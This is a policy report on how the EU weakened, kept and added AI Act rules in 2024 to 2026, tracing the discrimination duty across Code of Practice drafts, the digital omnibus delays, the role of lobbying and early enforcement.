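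Companies can still afford more staff to prepare for each meeting, so equal numbers of co-chairs do not guarantee equal influence. The Forum's role is also only advisory. This was its second meeting, held more than a year after the Commission published the Code and four months after the AI half of the omnibus became law. Its members are now considering whether to advise on AI companions or AI agents.

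## Were the rules watered down, and did lobbying do it?

The EU weakened its AI rules in several places between 2024 and 2026, though it also kept some that companies disliked and added new ones. The successive drafts show fairly precisely what changed, but they are less useful for explaining why. Like the lobbyists, governments and officials pushed for weaker rules, and delays in technical standards added to the pressure.

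### One duty, from the Act to the Code

The duty to assess large-scale discrimination is a useful test of whether the rules were watered down, because it changed from one version of the Code of Practice to the next. Article 55 of the AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Article 3(65) defines these as risks that are "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of such models and significantly affect the EU market because of the models' reach or their effects on, for example, public health or fundamental rights.

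The definition does not mention discrimination, but Recital 110, in the Act's preamble, lists harmful bias and discrimination among the risks, as the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) notes in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). Explanatory material that IEU Monitoring (2024) carried when drafting of the Code began also gives large-scale harmful discrimination as an example of a systemic risk.

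| Version of the Code | What signatories had to do about large-scale discrimination |
|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Treat it as a systemic risk |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Treat it as a systemic risk, except where someone misuses the model on purpose |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Nothing specific: it was on a list of risks "for potential consideration" |
| Final version, July 2025 | Consider it, then decide whether it is a systemic risk |

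The first draft, which the European Commission published, covered the subject in a single line. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explained that the duty should fall on the model's maker because many companies build products on the same model, so an illegal bias in it can spread to all of them. If a model rates women's CVs lower, for example, every hiring tool built on it may do the same.

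The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* cut the compulsory list to four risks: cyberattacks, attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over a model. The drafters wrote that some of the dropped risks were serious, but that other laws dealt with them better. They mentioned the GDPR and the AI Act's own rules for AI systems.

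The drafters also had an argument from the Act's wording. If a systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, discrimination fits the definition poorly, because a crude CV filter from ten years ago can discriminate too. CDT called this interpretation narrow. Lawmakers had named discrimination in the recital, which suggests they thought it qualified. But a recital only helps courts interpret a law and creates no duties itself, so the drafters' reading was at least defensible.

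### Two letters about the third draft

In late March 2025, current and former lawmakers who had negotiated the Act protested in a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology. Fortune published the letter in full. Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that seven members of the Parliament signed it. The lawmakers called it "dangerous, undemocratic" to use a code of practice to narrow a law that the Parliament and the governments had agreed on. They warned that if tests for such risks became voluntary, AI companies that adopted more extreme political positions could distort European elections.

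Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat who had been one of the Parliament's lead negotiators, told Fortune that there was pressure from the United States. He thought it naive to expect weaker rules to satisfy the Trump administration. After just meeting the AI Office's experts, he was hopeful that they would reverse the changes.

A month later the US government criticised the same draft from the other side. Bertuzzi and Whitford (2025), in *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models*, reported that the US mission in Brussels had written to the Commission and several European governments saying the EU should not adopt the Code in its current form. Haeck (2025), in *EU sails past deadline to tame AI models amid vocal US opposition*, quotes the US complaint that "several elements in the code are not found in the AI Act", which was also the main objection of Meta,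 Google and their lobby groups. Washington apparently also wanted the EU to pause the Act's whole phased introduction until it had dealt with American concerns, according to a person familiar with the letter cited in *US pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* (2025), a Bloomberg report published in The Star.

The drafters removed discrimination from the compulsory list in March, before this letter, so the letter cannot have caused the change, though earlier pressure might have. In February 2025 the US vice-president, JD Vance, warned European countries against "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. The same month Joel Kaplan, Meta's global policy chief, said that Meta would not sign the Code, as Euronews (2025) reported.

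European companies also wanted a lighter text. Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden* reports that twelve digital associations called the third draft an "encouraging" but insufficient step.

### The final Code

The final *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) partly restored the coverage of discrimination. When signatories list the risks a model might pose, they must now draw on examples that include risks to non-discrimination. They then analyse each risk and decide whether it is systemic. The drafters also expanded the list of capabilities that can give rise to systemic risk. It now includes capabilities that could seriously and persistently infringe fundamental rights.

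The four compulsory risks get much stricter treatment. A signatory must count each as systemic for every model the chapter covers, set measurable risk levels for it, and hold the model back if the risk is unacceptable. A company that decides discrimination isn't systemic need do nothing more about it. It can easily argue for that decision, because the final text requires a systemic risk to be specific to the most advanced capabilities. The duty therefore ended up stronger than in the third draft but clearly weaker than in the first two.

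Some other parts of the Code became stricter and others weaker. The second draft would have made signatories publish their safety frameworks and model reports, with sensitive parts removed. The third draft required publication only where it was necessary to assess or reduce risk. It also dropped the numerical performance indicators.

The drafters at first made the copyright rules stricter. The first draft encouraged companies to let rights-holders complain about the use of their works, and the second made this a commitment for all but smaller companies. The final version still included complaint handling. On the day it was published, CCIA Europe said that the copyright section had "worsened" and that the Code still imposed a disproportionate burden. It also objected to the requirement that independent experts test a model unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company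 cannot find anyone qualified. CCIA conceded that the drafters had made the safety measures clearer, but still called them too prescriptive.

The lawmakers who had protested in March were not satisfied either. Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that a group including Benifei and the Irish member Michael McNamara complained of last-minute cuts to public transparency and weaker measures on risk. They asked why most model makers had reportedly seen the full final text when nobody had consulted the Parliament. In June, Nemitz and Oueslati had made a similar claim about early access, though both accounts may come from the same sources.

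Benifei also said that model makers had "obtained important concessions" and so had no excuse for ignoring the Code. On 16 July he and McNamara, who co-led the Parliament's working group on the Act, accepted the Code as a "compromise that retains core protections", according to MLex's *Leading EU lawmakers give blessing to AI Act's code of practice* (2025). They said the drafters had reached it amid intense lobbying, time pressure and geopolitical tension.

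Most of the large Western model makers signed. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in another way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign, as *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)* records. Kaplan had announced that decision before the third draft existed, and the concessions in later versions did not change Meta's position.

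### From a refused pause to the digital omnibus

In July 2025 the Commission refused the two-year pause that European companies had asked for. In November it proposed to delay the high-risk rules after all, in the AI half of the digital omnibus.

IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* reports that talks collapsed during the final negotiations in late April 2026 because the Parliament wanted to leave AI in products such as medical devices and toys mostly to the safety laws for those products. National governments resisted. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, had backed lighter rules for industrial AI, and Siemens told POLITICO that the reform had to stop "double regulation". The Future of Life Institute reported that German Social Democrats urged their colleagues in the European Parliament to oppose any such weakening, partly because they thought it would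 help foreign companies more than European ones. The Next Web (2026) reported that more than 40 organisations had also written to the Parliament to object, raising concerns about biometric identification and AI in schools and medicine.

Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, after nine hours of talks. The Parliament approved it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June (Shumaker, *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). It took effect on 27 July (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026), six days before most of the high-risk rules would have started.

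| Result | Rules affected |
|---|---|
| Delayed | High-risk rules, by 16 months for uses such as hiring and by a year for AI in regulated products |
| Delayed | Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, to 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Delayed | The deadline for setting up regulatory sandboxes, to 2 August 2027 |
| Weakened | Machinery with AI has to meet only its own sector's safety rules, with added safeguards |
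| Weakened | Some exemptions for small companies now cover somewhat larger ones too |
| Kept in reduced form | The duty to register systems in an EU database |
| Kept | The "strict necessity" test for using sensitive data to find and correct bias |
| Kept | The August 2025 and August 2026 start dates for general-purpose models |
| Added | Bans on AI-generated sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material |
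| Added | AI Office supervision of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model |

Sidley's *EU Lawmakers Reach Provisional Agreement to Delay Key EU AI Act Obligations* (2026) shows that lawmakers undid part of the Commission's plan to make it easier to use sensitive data to check AI systems for discrimination. For example, a company may need data on applicants' ethnicity to check whether a hiring tool discriminates by ethnic origin. Lawmakers restored the condition that the use be strictly necessary, so the provider of a high-risk system must first show that anonymous or artificial data would not be enough, and must delete the sensitive data afterwards.

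The Commission had similarly proposed to drop registration for systems in high-risk fields that their makers judge exempt from the high-risk rules. Without registration, outsiders would have been unlikely to notice that a company had exempted itself. The duty survived in a lighter form. Addleshaw Goddard and Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026) both list registration among the changes.

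Critics saw the deal as Europe giving in to Big Tech, according to a news report carried in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Council, Parliament agree to water down AI Act*. The law firm DLA Piper denies that the omnibus suspends the Act or deregulates wholesale. That is right about the Act as a whole, but for someone rejected by a faulty hiring tool in early 2027, the delay has much the same effect as a suspension.

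The delay also undermines one of the reasons for weakening the Code. In March 2025 the drafters justified dropping discrimination partly by citing the Act's rules for AI systems. Eight months later the Commission proposed postponing the most important of those rules. The GDPR and ordinary discrimination law still apply, but the Act's specific protections against biased hiring software will not start until December 2027.

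### Did lobbying cause the changes?

Lobbying may explain why the rules changed. Companies had better access than their critics, asked for lighter duties and more time, and got some of both. The Commission dropped its opposition to a delay less than five months after large companies publicly asked for one. According to the news report on the May deal, the drive to simplify EU rules came after businesses complained about red tape.

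The best alternative explanation for the high-risk delay is that technical standards were late, which is the reason lawmakers gave in the law itself. But that doesn't explain why machinery got special treatment or larger companies got exemptions, and it has nothing to do with the Code.

Mario Draghi's report on competitiveness explains the general direction of the changes better than their details. It had made cutting red tape a priority before most of these events, and the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* presented the final adoption as a step towards "a more competitive European Union". But that motive could have produced many different packages, including one that delayed the rules for general-purpose models.

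Demands from member states explain some of the details, especially on industrial AI, but they are hard to separate from lobbying. Merz and Siemens made much the same argument about double regulation. Merz may have adopted it from German industry or reached it himself, since a German chancellor has obvious reasons to care about machine makers. But the governments did not act as a bloc for industry, because in April they resisted the Parliament's wider exemption for products.

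US pressure does not explain the omnibus well. Washington reportedly wanted the entire Act paused, and the model makers were mainly concerned about the rules for general-purpose AI. Those rules started on time, and the AI Office gained powers over the same companies. American policy may have had a less direct effect. CEPA's *The Washington Effect* describes European leaders who called for a pause because they feared falling behind if the United States moved ahead with lighter rules.

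A match between what companies requested and what the EU did does not prove that lobbying caused the changes. Officials may already have planned a change when a company asked for it, and lobbyists often ask for what they expect to get. Companies also make many requests, so a list of the successful ones exaggerates their influence. The companies did not get a pause for general-purpose models or the copyright section they wanted, and the delay to the high-risk rules was shorter than the two years they requested.

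The same reasoning would give the lawmakers credit for changing the Code. They protested about discrimination in March, Benifei met the AI Office, and the final text was stronger on that point. Their letter may well have helped, but the drafters also received comments from hundreds of other participants. The unshared minutes of the provider workshops might show who persuaded the drafters of what.

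Industry also lobbied over the guidelines that would accompany the Code. In EuroISPA's *Joint Industry Statement* (2025), CCIA Europe, the Business Software Alliance and other associations asked for an "innovation-friendly approach" to them. That request isn't evidence that the Commission softened the guidelines in response. Showing that would require comparing the published guidelines with an earlier version, as one can do with the Code and its drafts. An accusation about an implementing act would need the same kind of evidence.

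### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, as planned. It can demand information, examine models and order recalls, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025). It can also fine model makers up to 3% of annual sales. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the AI Office was getting 38 more staff and that the Commission had opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

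The Commission listed the Code's four compulsory risks in its announcement and added "threats to fundamental rights", so it may still ask companies about discrimination. A signatory could answer that it had followed the Code and found no systemic risk of that kind.

The first known cases concern safety. Uuk reports that by late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about incidents involving their models. It asked how many there had been, how they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

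Three non-profit groups, with two members of the Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, have urged EU leaders in an open letter to have the Commission follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They point out that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and they want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including how much computing power a company has used and how its models performed in tests.
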